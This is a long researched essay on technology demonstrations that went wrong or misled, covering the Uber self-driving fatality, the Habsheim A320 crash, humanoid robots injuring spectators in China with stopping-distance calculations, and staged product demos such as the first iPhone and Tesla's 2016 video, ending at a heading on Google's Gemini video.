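The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

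Uber had limited the car's emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or building up the braking faster than a set rate, the system did nothing for one second. This gave it time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause started. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

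The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how these settings affected the crash. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly, or hit Herzberg at around 15 mph if they had taken 0.2 seconds to respond. But Uber let the braking build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so removing only the pause would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the braking build up four times as fast.

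The XC90 also came with City Safety, Volvo's own automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and City Safety avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

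Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the pedestrian function was rated only up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling, so the real result might have been worse. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. By December 2018, Uber had also resolved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

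That left the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

However, research has consistently found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. Uber had also weakened this last protection in autumn 2017 by cutting the operators in each car from two to one, who had to log events as well as watch the road. It also seldom checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against phone use between April 2017 and February 2018.

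### The ride planned for the chief executive

The NTSB did not mention a demonstration in any of its findings. The link between the crash and a demonstration comes from news reports about Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Soon after the crash, Matousek relayed a New York Times report that staff were anxious to impress him with a test ride planned for April (*Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride*). Fortune (2018) reported that he had cancelled an April visit to Phoenix. Uber said the cancellation was unrelated to the crash.

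Business Insider published a fuller account that November, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. Staff called the event "Dara's ride", and their managers were also planning a big public demonstration for the end of the year. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for that demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said they were doing this for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers who were not paying attention if the operator did not take over in time.

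The timing is suggestive. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that developers can make a ride smoother simply by having the car brake for fewer things. Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, report that a wish to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive. But one insider, an engineer, attributed the unit's problems to poor communication between teams, with one team not knowing that another had disabled a feature.

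The engineers' explanation is also plausible. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. It is unclear how many followed needless braking, but the engineers had reason to worry about sudden stops. The change could have appealed both to engineers trying to prevent rear-end collisions and to managers wanting a comfortable ride. An investigator would need the discussions that led to the email to tell which motive mattered more. Ride comfort is a weaker explanation for switching off City Safety, because the radars would have interfered with each other anyway.

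### A Volvo that could not detect pedestrians

In a video that spread online in May 2015, a Volvo XC60 in the Dominican Republic backs up slowly, pauses and accelerates into two men who are watching the demonstration. Both were bruised. According to Fortune (2015), Volvo spokesman Stefan Elfström said a dealer had been trying to show off City Safety. The car's version of the system could help avoid low-speed collisions with other vehicles, but detecting pedestrians required a $3,000 option that the car did not have. Autoblog's *Volvo XC60 safety demonstration goes awry* (2015) quotes Elfström as saying that "there was nothing wrong with the car itself".

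Other statements from Volvo complicate this explanation. In IBTimes UK's *Auto-braking Volvo crash video proves self-driving cars can't save us from our own stupidity*, another spokesman, Johan Larsson, says the people in the video seemed to be demonstrating pedestrian detection. The dealer may have confused the two systems. Larsson also thought, according to The Independent, that the way the driver accelerated would probably have overridden pedestrian detection even if the car had had it. A few days later, Firstpost's *Volvo issues clarification on 'Volvo car knocks down man' video* (2015) reported that the driver had admitted switching City Safety off. By then Volvo was saying that pedestrian detection could have prevented the accident, which is hard to reconcile with Larsson's remark about the acceleration.

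If all these details are right, the car lacked the sensor it needed, the driver had switched off the braking it did have, and pressing the accelerator would have overridden the optional system even if it had been fitted. Volvo had a commercial interest in blaming the dealer. But it consistently said that the car could not recognise a person, which was enough to make the demonstration dangerous. The dealer could have found this out safely by putting a dummy in front of the car, as Thatcham later did.

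### The Airbus at Habsheim

Investigators had much better evidence about a display flight that went wrong on 26 June 1988, long before modern AI. An Air France Airbus A320, delivered two days earlier, was to fly slowly past the crowd at an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France, with 136 people on board. The A320 was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers translate the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces and can keep the aircraft within set limits.

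Two of the aircraft's automatic protections depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A slow aircraft has to fly at a larger angle to stay up, but beyond a certain point the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. A function called Alpha Floor added engine power when the angle reached 15 degrees, but only above 100 feet, and the pilots could disable it. Another protection, which the pilots could not disable, took over at 14.5 degrees and kept the angle from exceeding 17.5.

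The captain, Michel Asseline, was in charge of A320 training at Air France. According to the *Final report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988* (1988) by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, he planned to pass at 100 feet with the angle of attack at its maximum and Alpha Floor disengaged. He presumably disengaged Alpha Floor because its burst of power would have spoiled the slow pass.

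The pilots did not know the airfield well. Air France staff had planned a pass over its paved runway, but the documents the crew received that morning specified neither a runway nor a height, and nobody briefed them in person. The crowd was standing beside a different runway, a 640-metre grass strip, and the pilots were already below 100 feet when they turned to line up with it. A forest with trees about 12 metres (40 feet) high began 60 metres beyond the end of the strip.

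The aircraft kept descending and levelled off at about 30 feet, lower than the treetops ahead, with its engines idling and its speed falling. Asseline applied full power about five seconds before it hit the trees. The engines sped up as he had commanded, but too late, and the aircraft sank into the forest and caught fire. Three passengers died in the fire: a disabled boy, a girl who could not open her seat belt, and a woman who had probably turned back to help the girl.

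Asseline had switched off Alpha Floor, but it would not have worked at 30 feet even if he had left it on. Even an active system probably would not have saved the aircraft. The flight recorder shows an angle of attack of 13 degrees when he applied full power, so an automatic system set to 15 degrees would have reacted no sooner than he did. The other protection worked and helped to prevent a stall, but it was not designed to detect trees. The cabin's emergency lighting, another safeguard, did not come on because of an error in its program.

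Asseline disputed the official findings. He said the engines had not responded when he first asked for power, and blamed the fly-by-wire system. The investigators, as quoted by Aviation Safety Network, blamed a combination of factors that included idling engines and the "late application of go-around power". They added that if the pilots had not meant to go below 100 feet, they may have failed to take proper account of what they could see and hear. In 1997, a French court convicted five people, including both pilots, of involuntary manslaughter.

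Some critics claimed that somebody had tampered with the flight recorders and removed four seconds of data. According to the BEA, technicians at first misread eight seconds of the tape, probably because of a fold or dust, and their software did not print four of those seconds. They recovered all the data after cleaning and smoothing the tape. The suspicion may have begun there, although the critics also pointed to a recording from the control tower. The investigators separately worked out the engine speeds from the sound on the cockpit tape and compared that sound with a video of the crash. These sources agree, which makes the official account considerably more convincing than Asseline's. The computers did limit how far he could raise the nose, but the aircraft was so slow that raising the nose further would probably have risked a stall.

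An order of June 1984 already prohibited carrying passengers on such flights, according to a French government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Less than two weeks after the crash, ministers also barred airliners from air shows unless the head of civil aviation granted an exception.

### Showing machines that do not meet the rules

European Union law is more permissive about showing unfinished machines. Under Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), member states may not stop an exhibitor from showing non-compliant machinery at a trade fair, exhibition, demonstration or similar event. A visible sign must make clear that the machine does not comply and will not be available until it does. Demonstrations also require adequate measures to protect people. According to cecheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the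 older Machinery Directive remains in force, and its Article 6 contains much the same rule.

The exception exists so that a manufacturer can show buyers a prototype before it fully complies, while their comments can still influence the design. It suits a machine that stays in one place, such as an industrial press, because the exhibitor can put a fence around it and the sign next to it, and visitors can read the sign before they come close.

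A robot that walks among visitors is harder to fit into this arrangement. It may come up behind someone who has never seen the sign. Even a visitor who reads the sign learns only that the robot does not comply, not how far it can reach or how quickly it can stop. The requirement to protect people matters more, but what counts as "adequate" is largely a matter of judgement. An exhibitor who wants visitors to mingle with the robot will be reluctant to use a barrier, and may instead rely on an employee with a stop button. That employee would have much the same job as Uber's operator, with less time to react if the robot is within arm's reach of a visitor.

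A fixed rule, like the French ban on carrying passengers on display flights, would be easier to enforce than this broadly worded one. It could require exhibitors to keep visitors out of reach of any moving robot that does not comply, unless they can produce test results showing that it stops safely near people. Broad wording can cover machines that its drafters did not foresee, and authorities can interpret it strictly, for example by deciding that nothing less than a barrier is adequate for a robot whose behaviour near people has not been tested. But a fair may last only a few days, which leaves inspectors little time to decide this for each robot.

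## Robots performing close to spectators

An employee with a stop button can protect a visitor only if the employee notices the danger early enough and the robot then stops quickly. Both are hard to guarantee when a humanoid robot dances or does martial arts within a few steps of a crowd. Between November 2025 and June 2026, humanoids performing or practising in China struck or knocked over at least five spectators, four of them children. Most of these robots seem to have been carrying out movements their operators had started.

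### Why a performing robot does not avoid people

A performing humanoid usually follows a stored routine, much as a player piano follows a paper roll:

1. Developers record a human dancer or martial artist, or animate the movement on a computer. They convert it into a file of target angles for every joint at every instant.
2. An operator starts the routine with a remote control.
3. A balance controller compares each target pose with the sensor readings and moves the joints towards it without tipping the robot over.
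4. The cycle repeats until the file ends.

Lei Yonglin, who rents out robots in Changsha, says in China Daily's *Robots take center stage* (2026) that a software update can give a robot a new routine in 30 minutes, while a human performer might need days to learn one.

A humanoid robot's controller must update its readings of the robot's own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate the whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with an engineer who helped write China's first national standards for humanoids. A kick lasting half a second therefore involves at least 25 recalculations, but none of them requires information about where the spectators are. If the foot hits a child, the controller responds to the impact as it would to any other push, by driving the joints back towards their targets.

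Many humanoids also have cameras or laser scanners that could detect people. But the engineer Zhou Di warns that objects easily block these sensors, children run about unpredictably, and a moving robot may not avoid them reliably (reported by 胡 in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, 2026, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

Interrupting a routine is also difficult. During a spin kick the robot turns on one leg, so freezing its joints would probably make it fall. The software could wait until both feet are on the floor, but the kick would be over by then.

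### Spectators struck at shows

The best-documented injury was to a five-year-old girl on 12 November 2025, at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, where her kindergarten had brought its pupils to see a robot. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026) draws on interviews with the museum and with the girl's mother, who had watched the surveillance footage. The children were standing around the robot when its operator steered it towards them. It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit the girl, who had not moved, on the upper lip. She needed three stitches, and later five laser treatments for the scar.

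The mother said there was no rigid barrier, no cordon and nobody keeping the children back. According to the museum, the operator, who worked for the contractor Anda Chuangzhan, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The museum also said the robot was still in a training phase and was not giving a scheduled performance. This is a weak defence, because it means the operator was practising a high kick next to a group of small children. The family asked for the operator's training records and the robot's operating log, but nine months later nobody had produced either.

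The girl lost four teeth, but only one, a milk tooth, came out at once, according to 紫牛新闻. The kick loosened another, which fell out afterwards, and two more came out during later treatment because of damage to the gum. Some headlines, including the one on 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), said that the kick had knocked out all four.

One morning in March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing on a stage behind a cordon in a shopping mall in Linyi, Shandong province. 法治日报's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026) reports that staff repeatedly told people to stay back, but children climbed over the line to touch the robots. A robot's leg hit one of the boys during a continuous martial-arts sequence. Liu Xiaocheng of the rental company said that the robot could not stop in time once it had received the command. His company had a reason to stress the warnings, though it also paid all the boy's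 medical costs.

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, which collects news reports, records that the robot was performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers, and that it was probably a G1, a small model made by the Chinese company Unitree. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. She also complained that staff were slow to react, according to Zwiezen (2026), in *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*.

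A popular copy of the Urumqi video was titled "Robot goes rogue and kicks child". Nobody has established the cause, but the robot was performing in a martial-arts show, so the spin kick was probably part of its routine and the boy was standing in the way. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) claims in a subheading that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". The article is written as comedy and quotes no engineer, so the subheading is not evidence.

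There is less evidence for the other two injuries. On 3 February 2026, a robot collided with an elderly spectator in the lobby of a mall in Chengdu and both fell, according to Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*, which relays local reports. 中国新闻周刊 adds that the robot was about 1.6 metres tall, that there was no physical barrier, and that the spectator was bruised. It also reports that the robot had left its planned path, which suggests that in this case the robot did go wrong.

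In the fifth case, a dancing robot's arm hit a child's face in a Shaanxi mall. The source, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), is an AI-generated summary. It attributes the collision to an "AI malfunction" because the robot did not detect the child and kept dancing. But a robot with no function for detecting people would also do this when working normally.

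None of these reports gives a measured distance. The girl in Xiangyang must have been within a leg's length of the robot after it stepped forward, and the boy in Linyi was close enough to touch a robot.

### Three earlier incidents

On 9 February 2025, a Unitree H1 in festival dress was walking past visitors at a Spring Festival event in Tianjin. When someone held out a hand, the robot lurched forward, head first. The visitors were behind a barricade, and staff pulled the robot back. Asia Business Daily reports that there was no major incident, but it opens its article by saying that the robot "attacked visitors". OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) uses the same word.

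The manufacturer blamed program settings or sensor errors, which is too vague to check. The robot may instead have stumbled. When a walking robot trips, its controller swings a foot forward quickly to catch the fall, which can look like a lunge from the front. Whatever the cause, the barricade mattered because the robot weighs 47 kilograms and can move at 3.3 metres per second.

In November 2016, a wheeled robot at a technology fair in Shenzhen drove into a glass booth, and a falling fragment cut a visitor's ankle. The Daily Mail's *Tech-fair visitor is injured after a robot designed to teach CHILDREN* (2016) said in its headline that the robot "loses control". But the fair's organisers found that an exhibitor's employee had pressed the forward key instead of reverse, according to 人民日报's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026). The manufacturer added that the robot's visor was open, which switched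 off its obstacle sensors, and that the employee did not stop the robot in time.

In the third incident, a chess-playing robot arm gripped and broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow in July 2022. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the boy had made his move before the arm had finished its own. An arm that only picks up pieces from known squares can do so without recognising fingers, and the organisers relied on children to wait their turn.

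### How far away spectators need to be

Safety engineers calculate how far people in a factory must stay from a moving robot. ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot stops. In a simplified form, the separation distance S is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

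- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches. Engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, if nothing measures it.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot begins to stop.
- T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- v_r is the speed at which the robot approaches the person, and B is how far it travels while stopping.
- C allows for an arm reaching past a sensor before the sensor responds.
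- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a robot moves forward at 0.5 metres per second, the highest speed recommended near people in China's new standards, according to 北京日报. If it reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, it travels 0.05 metres before it begins to slow down and about 0.13 metres while slowing. Suppose also that C and Z total 0.3 metres. The second column of figures shows what happens if nobody can interrupt the routine and it continues for three seconds.

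| Contribution to the distance | Robot stops in 0.6 seconds | Routine runs on for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks closer | 0.96 m | 4.80 m |
| Robot moves closer | 0.18 m | 1.50 m |
| Margins | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance | 1.4 m | 6.6 m |

The distance starts at the furthest point the robot's hands or feet can reach, not at its body. The speed limit of 0.5 metres per second applies to walking, but a foot in a spin kick moves much faster.

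Children often run, and many five-year-olds can reach 3 metres per second. At that speed, a child covers 1.8 metres in 0.6 seconds and 9 metres in three seconds, which raises the two separation distances to 2.3 and 10.8 metres. Few malls could keep an 11-metre gap around a robot, so an organiser who cannot make the robot stop sooner has to prevent children from entering the area around it.

The reaction time of 0.1 seconds also assumes that a sensor triggers the stop. If an employee has to do it, they must see the child, understand the danger and find the button. If that takes an extra second, the distance needed to stop safely grows by 2.1 metres at walking pace, because the child and the robot both keep moving.

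ISO's main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025). An ISO draft on mobile robots defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Factory workers receive training and have little reason to run up to a machine and touch it. The same arithmetic applies in a mall, but a show needs more cautious assumptions about speed and behaviour.

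The formula would have helped in Xiangyang mainly by drawing attention to the robot's own movement. The girl stood still, so the robot closed the whole distance with two steps and the length of its leg. A fence two metres beyond the performing area would very likely have prevented the injury if the operator had kept the robot inside that area.

In Linyi the boy crossed a line meant to keep him out. A cordon two metres from the robots' reach gives staff 1.25 seconds to respond to someone who walks through it. A fence at the same distance gives them much longer if a small child cannot easily climb it. The children in Linyi had gone close enough to touch the robots, so staff may also have had time to hold back the next kick if the sequence had not already begun.

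### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A robot that responds instantly to the stop button can still hurt someone as it stops. Engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and bringing it to a controlled halt before cutting the power. When an arm bolted to the floor loses power, brakes usually lock its joints and the arm stays where it is. A standing humanoid stays upright only because its leg motors keep making small corrections. Without power, it collapses if its joints go slack or topples over if they lock.

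A robot whose joints lock falls quickly, roughly like a pendulum standing on its end. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a small lean grows about 2.7-fold every 0.3 seconds (the square root of 0.9 metres divided by gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared). A robot that leans by one degree when its joints lock will lean by 30 degrees about 1.2 seconds later. A bystander might just have time to step away, but a small child probably would not. An adult-sized robot that falls flat can hit anyone within about 1.75 metres, so spectators need to stand farther away than that, and also out of reach of a kick.

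Some robots have a gentler setting, often called damping mode, in which the motors resist movement but do not hold a pose, so the robot sinks instead of dropping. It can still fall over if it is off balance when the mode starts. 法治日报 reports that in May 2026, Tang Yixiang, who runs a rental business, was preparing a show at a school in Wuhan when an operator touched the wrong control and put a robot into damping mode as it was standing up. The robot lost its balance, fell and damaged its camera.

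A better stop would have the robot put both feet down and kneel or sit before switching off. This takes longer, perhaps a second or more, during which the limbs are still moving under power. It also requires working sensors, motors and balance software. If one of these caused the emergency, cutting the power may be the only option. Hanging the robot from a frame prevents the fall but causes other problems if the robot's feet leave the ground, as happened with REK's suspended Unitree H1.

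A collapse in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a safe stop from a failure. At Computex, the Taipei computer trade show, a Qualcomm executive was presenting the company's new robotics hardware next to 4NE1, a humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics that uses the hardware. The robot walked on, stood still for a while, and then fell. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) describes it folding backwards on itself. Several people covered the robot and carried it off, dropping it once on the way.

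According to TechSpot, Qualcomm described the fall as a planned "safe-collapse" sequence, in which the robot sinks to its knees to avoid harming anything nearby. Such a sequence makes sense for the reasons above, and also because a robot that bends its knees first falls from a lower height and covers less floor than one that topples at full length. But the robot folded backwards, which does not sound much like a controlled descent, and the executive was standing right beside it.

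Both descriptions could be accurate if the robot began to kneel and then lost its balance. Neura's records of the joint commands would show whether the motors were lowering the body or had stopped holding it up. Even if the sequence worked as designed, a standing robot would have started it only if it detected a fault, somebody sent a command, or the software raised a false alarm. The demonstration still failed, although the explanation makes the collapse look less dangerous.

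### A cheap robot and a short course

The robots that hurt spectators in China mostly belong to a new and fast-growing entertainment business. 胡 cites estimates by the research firm iiMedia that robot rental in China was worth about 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million) in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026. By April 2026, business records listed 153,000 companies connected with robot rental, though many of them may do little renting. 法治日报 reports that 38,200 of them registered in 2025, 55.7% more than in 2024.

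Operators have rushed into the business because robots can quickly pay for themselves. One leading manufacturer cut the price of a humanoid to 99,000 yuan in 2025, according to 中国新闻周刊. Lei told China Daily that his robots earn 3,000 to 5,000 yuan per show. At 4,000 yuan per show, such a robot would earn back its price in about 25 shows, not counting wages, transport and repairs. An amusement park manager, whom 中国新闻周刊 calls Huang Nan, said that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business.

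A former rental worker told 胡 that a quick learner can pick up how to operate a robot in an hour or two, and that robot operators, unlike drone pilots, do not need a licence. He also said that adults had become used to robot shows and that most of the people who gathered round were now children. Children are the spectators least likely to keep their distance.

Zhou told 胡 that many shows do not reduce the robots' torque or range of movement, because they want the full effect. With less torque, the limbs accelerate more slowly and hit at a lower speed. A foot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. But a robot needs strong motors both to perform a spin kick and to recover from a stumble, so a company that turns down the torque has to choose a gentler routine, such as waving or slow dancing, and give up the movements that draw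 the biggest crowds.

Zhou also said operators may not know how to use the emergency stop button, or may have put it somewhere awkward. He wants rigid barriers when robots kick or swing their arms, compulsory limits on torque and movement, and a stop button within reach. Huang's park already does some of this. It trains all its staff, uses four regular operators, sends a safety officer to every show, bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children, and clears the crowd before any big movement. Huang said such precautions depend entirely on each company's initiative.

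### Who pays for an injury

Chinese law has general rules for these accidents, but applying them requires knowing the cause. Zhang Li, a law professor, told 法治日报 that the rental company usually bears most of the responsibility if its operator made a mistake. Zhang said the organiser usually does if the floor was uneven or there was no fence, and the manufacturer may if the robot was defective or came without adequate warnings.

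In December 2025, a humanoid robot hired for a restaurant opening in Hangzhou tipped over on a red carpet and smashed a drinks machine. The organiser blamed careless operation, while the rental company said it had asked in advance for a level floor. Their contract did not cover the accident, and each side bore its own losses.

After a traffic accident, the police issue a report that divides responsibility, as the lawyer Luo Sikai pointed out to 胡. A family whose child is kicked by a robot gets no such report, and the operating logs belong to the companies. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that may help. 人民日报 reports that people who cannot obtain evidence themselves can ask a court to collect it. This will help only if the robot kept a log and nobody has deleted it.

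The process can be slow without a neutral investigator, as it was in the Xiangyang case. The family wanted 150,000 yuan to settle everything, including future treatment of the scar. Anda Chuangzhan offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs and described it as humanitarian aid, not compensation. They had still not agreed in late August 2026, but a museum employee told Hu for the September article that they had settled, on terms that remain private.

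Insurance could pay victims sooner, and insurers might require barriers before covering a show. The market is still small. The first Chinese payout under a policy for this type of robot, in April 2026, was 5,976.87 yuan for a rented robot that had fallen over. Luo told 胡 that insurers have almost no past claims to base prices on, and that manufacturers may not want to share their data.

### Standards still in preparation

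No ISO standard yet covers the danger of a robot that falls when it stops. In a proposal for one, ISO explained that its rules for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, its rules for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance actively, and its standard for personal-care robots does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is a committee draft that experts are still reviewing and may change. It covers only industrial environments, so even the finished version would not apply directly to a mall or museum, though its methods for stopping a balancing robot could still be useful there.

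*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies. Most dealt with physical safety, including ways to avoid collisions and cope with falls. Fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, but many of their requirements concern ability, such as grasping a rigid object at least 90% of the time. The industry ministry has also proposed creating at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

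### Beijing's trial permits

One district of Beijing has started to regulate robot shows without waiting for these standards. In June 2026, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, where many robot companies have offices, adopted a plan for "sandbox" approvals, which let companies try out products that existing rules do not fit. 华 (2026) reports in *北京经开区“沙盒审批”助力新兴产业合规发展* that the plan allows robots to count as performers and requires a dedicated safety officer at each show. Like the EU's exception for trade fairs, the plan gives companies a legal way to show machines before rules for them are in place.

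The district issued the first permits to three companies on 20 August 2026. The permits cover a dancing robot that interacts with its audience, a four-robot band, and a dance troupe of Unitree G1s. 北京青年报's *北京经开区在新业态审批监管领域再次迈出开创性步伐* (2026) explains that a permit allows performances only within set limits and for a set period. A company can apply for regular approval if the trial goes well.

北京经开区 (2026), the district's administration, describes a monitoring system that receives each robot's location, live video and operating data, and alerts officials to possible problems. It began with seven robots, 14 safety officers and 16 cameras. *北京经开区创新举措助力机器人表演规范化* (韩, 岳 and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, the companies also had to register every show and submit its content for review.

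Two safety officers per robot is far more supervision than there was when the girl in Xiangyang was injured, and the stored data could settle disputes like the one that followed. The companies welcome the permits because they previously did not know what counted as compliance. But seven robots are a tiny share of a business with tens of thousands of companies, and the firms that volunteer for inspection are probably more careful than most.

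The remote monitoring is also too slow to prevent a kick. An official who sees a child on a screen would have to contact the show, and by then the robot would have finished the movement. At that moment, the child's safety depends on the safety officer in the room, a quick and safe stop, and the distance to the crowd. The published descriptions of the scheme give no minimum distance or maximum stopping time. *全国首个，具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地北京经开区* (吴 and 李, 2026) mentions electronic fences that keep robots inside the performance area. Such a fence might have stopped the robot that left its path in Chengdu, but it would not have kept the boy in Linyi off the stage.

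## Hidden operators, chosen prompts and edited footage

Spectators at a robot show usually can't tell whether the machine is replaying a stored routine, choosing its own movements or copying a person in another room. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to buy the robot or invest in its maker. The table lists several ways presenters make a demonstration succeed, from the least misleading to the most.

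| Method | What the presenter does | What the audience may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed path | Follows a fixed sequence of steps that has worked before | The steps would work in any order |
| Selected takes | Films many runs and shows the best | The system works this well every time |
| Editing for speed | Cuts out the pauses | The system responds this fast |
| Undisclosed teleoperation | Has a hidden person control some or all of the robot | The robot does this by itself |
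| Function that does not exist | Acts out something the system cannot do | The system can do it |

The order is only rough, because how misleading a selected take is depends on how many others the makers threw away. A system that fails in four runs out of five still has an 89% chance of producing at least one clean take in ten attempts. The effect of a cut also depends on how the product is used. Removing ten seconds of silence from a phone call with an AI agent would hide a serious drawback, but the same cut would hardly matter in a demo of an agent that works in the background.

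One test of whether preparation has become deception is whether the audience would change their conclusion if they knew about it. A householder who learns that a vacuum-cleaner salesman brought his own dirt will still conclude that the machine picks up dirt. But if the salesman fitted a stronger motor than the one in the model on sale, a householder who finds out will no longer draw that conclusion.

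Almost any detail might shift an opinion slightly, so the change has to be large enough to affect a decision, such as whether to place an order. The result can also differ between members of one audience, because an engineer may assume the demonstration is scripted and a customer may not. The test covers only whether a demonstration misleads people, and finding out whether the presenter meant to mislead them takes other evidence, such as internal emails.

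### The first iPhone

When Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in San Francisco in January 2007, only about a hundred existed and the software was unfinished. Macmillan's *The Moon Mission*, an excerpt from Fred Vogelstein's book *Dogfight*, describes the preparations largely through Andy Grignon, the engineer in charge of the phone's radios. The phone could play part of a song but crashed before the end. It worked if Jobs sent an email and then browsed the web, but not the other way round. After hours of trial and error, the engineers found what they called "the golden path", a set of tasks in a fixed order that made the phone look as if it worked.

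The engineers soldered antenna wires to the phones to shorten the distance the Wi-Fi signal had to travel, and set the network to frequencies permitted in Japan but not in the United States, so the audience could not join it. AT&T brought in a portable cell tower. Jobs had several phones on stage because each one tended to run out of memory after a few tasks and had to restart. The engineers also fixed the signal display at five bars so the audience would not notice if the radio crashed.

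The demonstration worked, and Apple fixed the phone in time for its release, which Cult of Mac dates to 29 June 2007. The order of the steps in January made no difference to people who bought the finished phone that summer. But AT&T and Apple's shareholders had to form a judgement in January, when nobody watching could have known that Apple would fix the phone in time. Some of them would probably have doubted the launch date if they had known that the phone could not play a whole song. The five bars were more misleading than the golden path because they were a false reading. Reception in the hall was probably good, thanks to the tower, but the display hid an unreliable radio.

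### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video that, as Fortune (2023) describes it, shows a car driving itself along side streets, on a highway and through a parking lot while the man in the driver's seat never touches the wheel. The opening text says that he is there only "for legal reasons" and that "The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, dictated those words, according to internal emails cited in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023).

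Ashok Elluswamy, the director of software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, testified in July 2022 about how the team made the video (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2023). He was a software engineer on the team when it made the video, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*. The team first mapped the route in 3D, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and the car crashed into a fence when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside.

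Elluswamy testified that the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016. That would have been a fair purpose for a film labelled as a preview, but a Florida judge found no indication in the video that it was "aspirational", according to InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*. The video fails the test because a viewer who knew about the map, the takeovers and the fence would not have concluded that a Tesla could drive itself wherever its owner wanted to go.

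The mistake could be dangerous as well as expensive, because a driver who believes the car drives itself has less reason to watch the road. Tesla did tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Elluswamy was testifying in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, who crashed while using Autopilot in 2018, but it is unclear whether Huang had seen the video.

### Google's Gemini video

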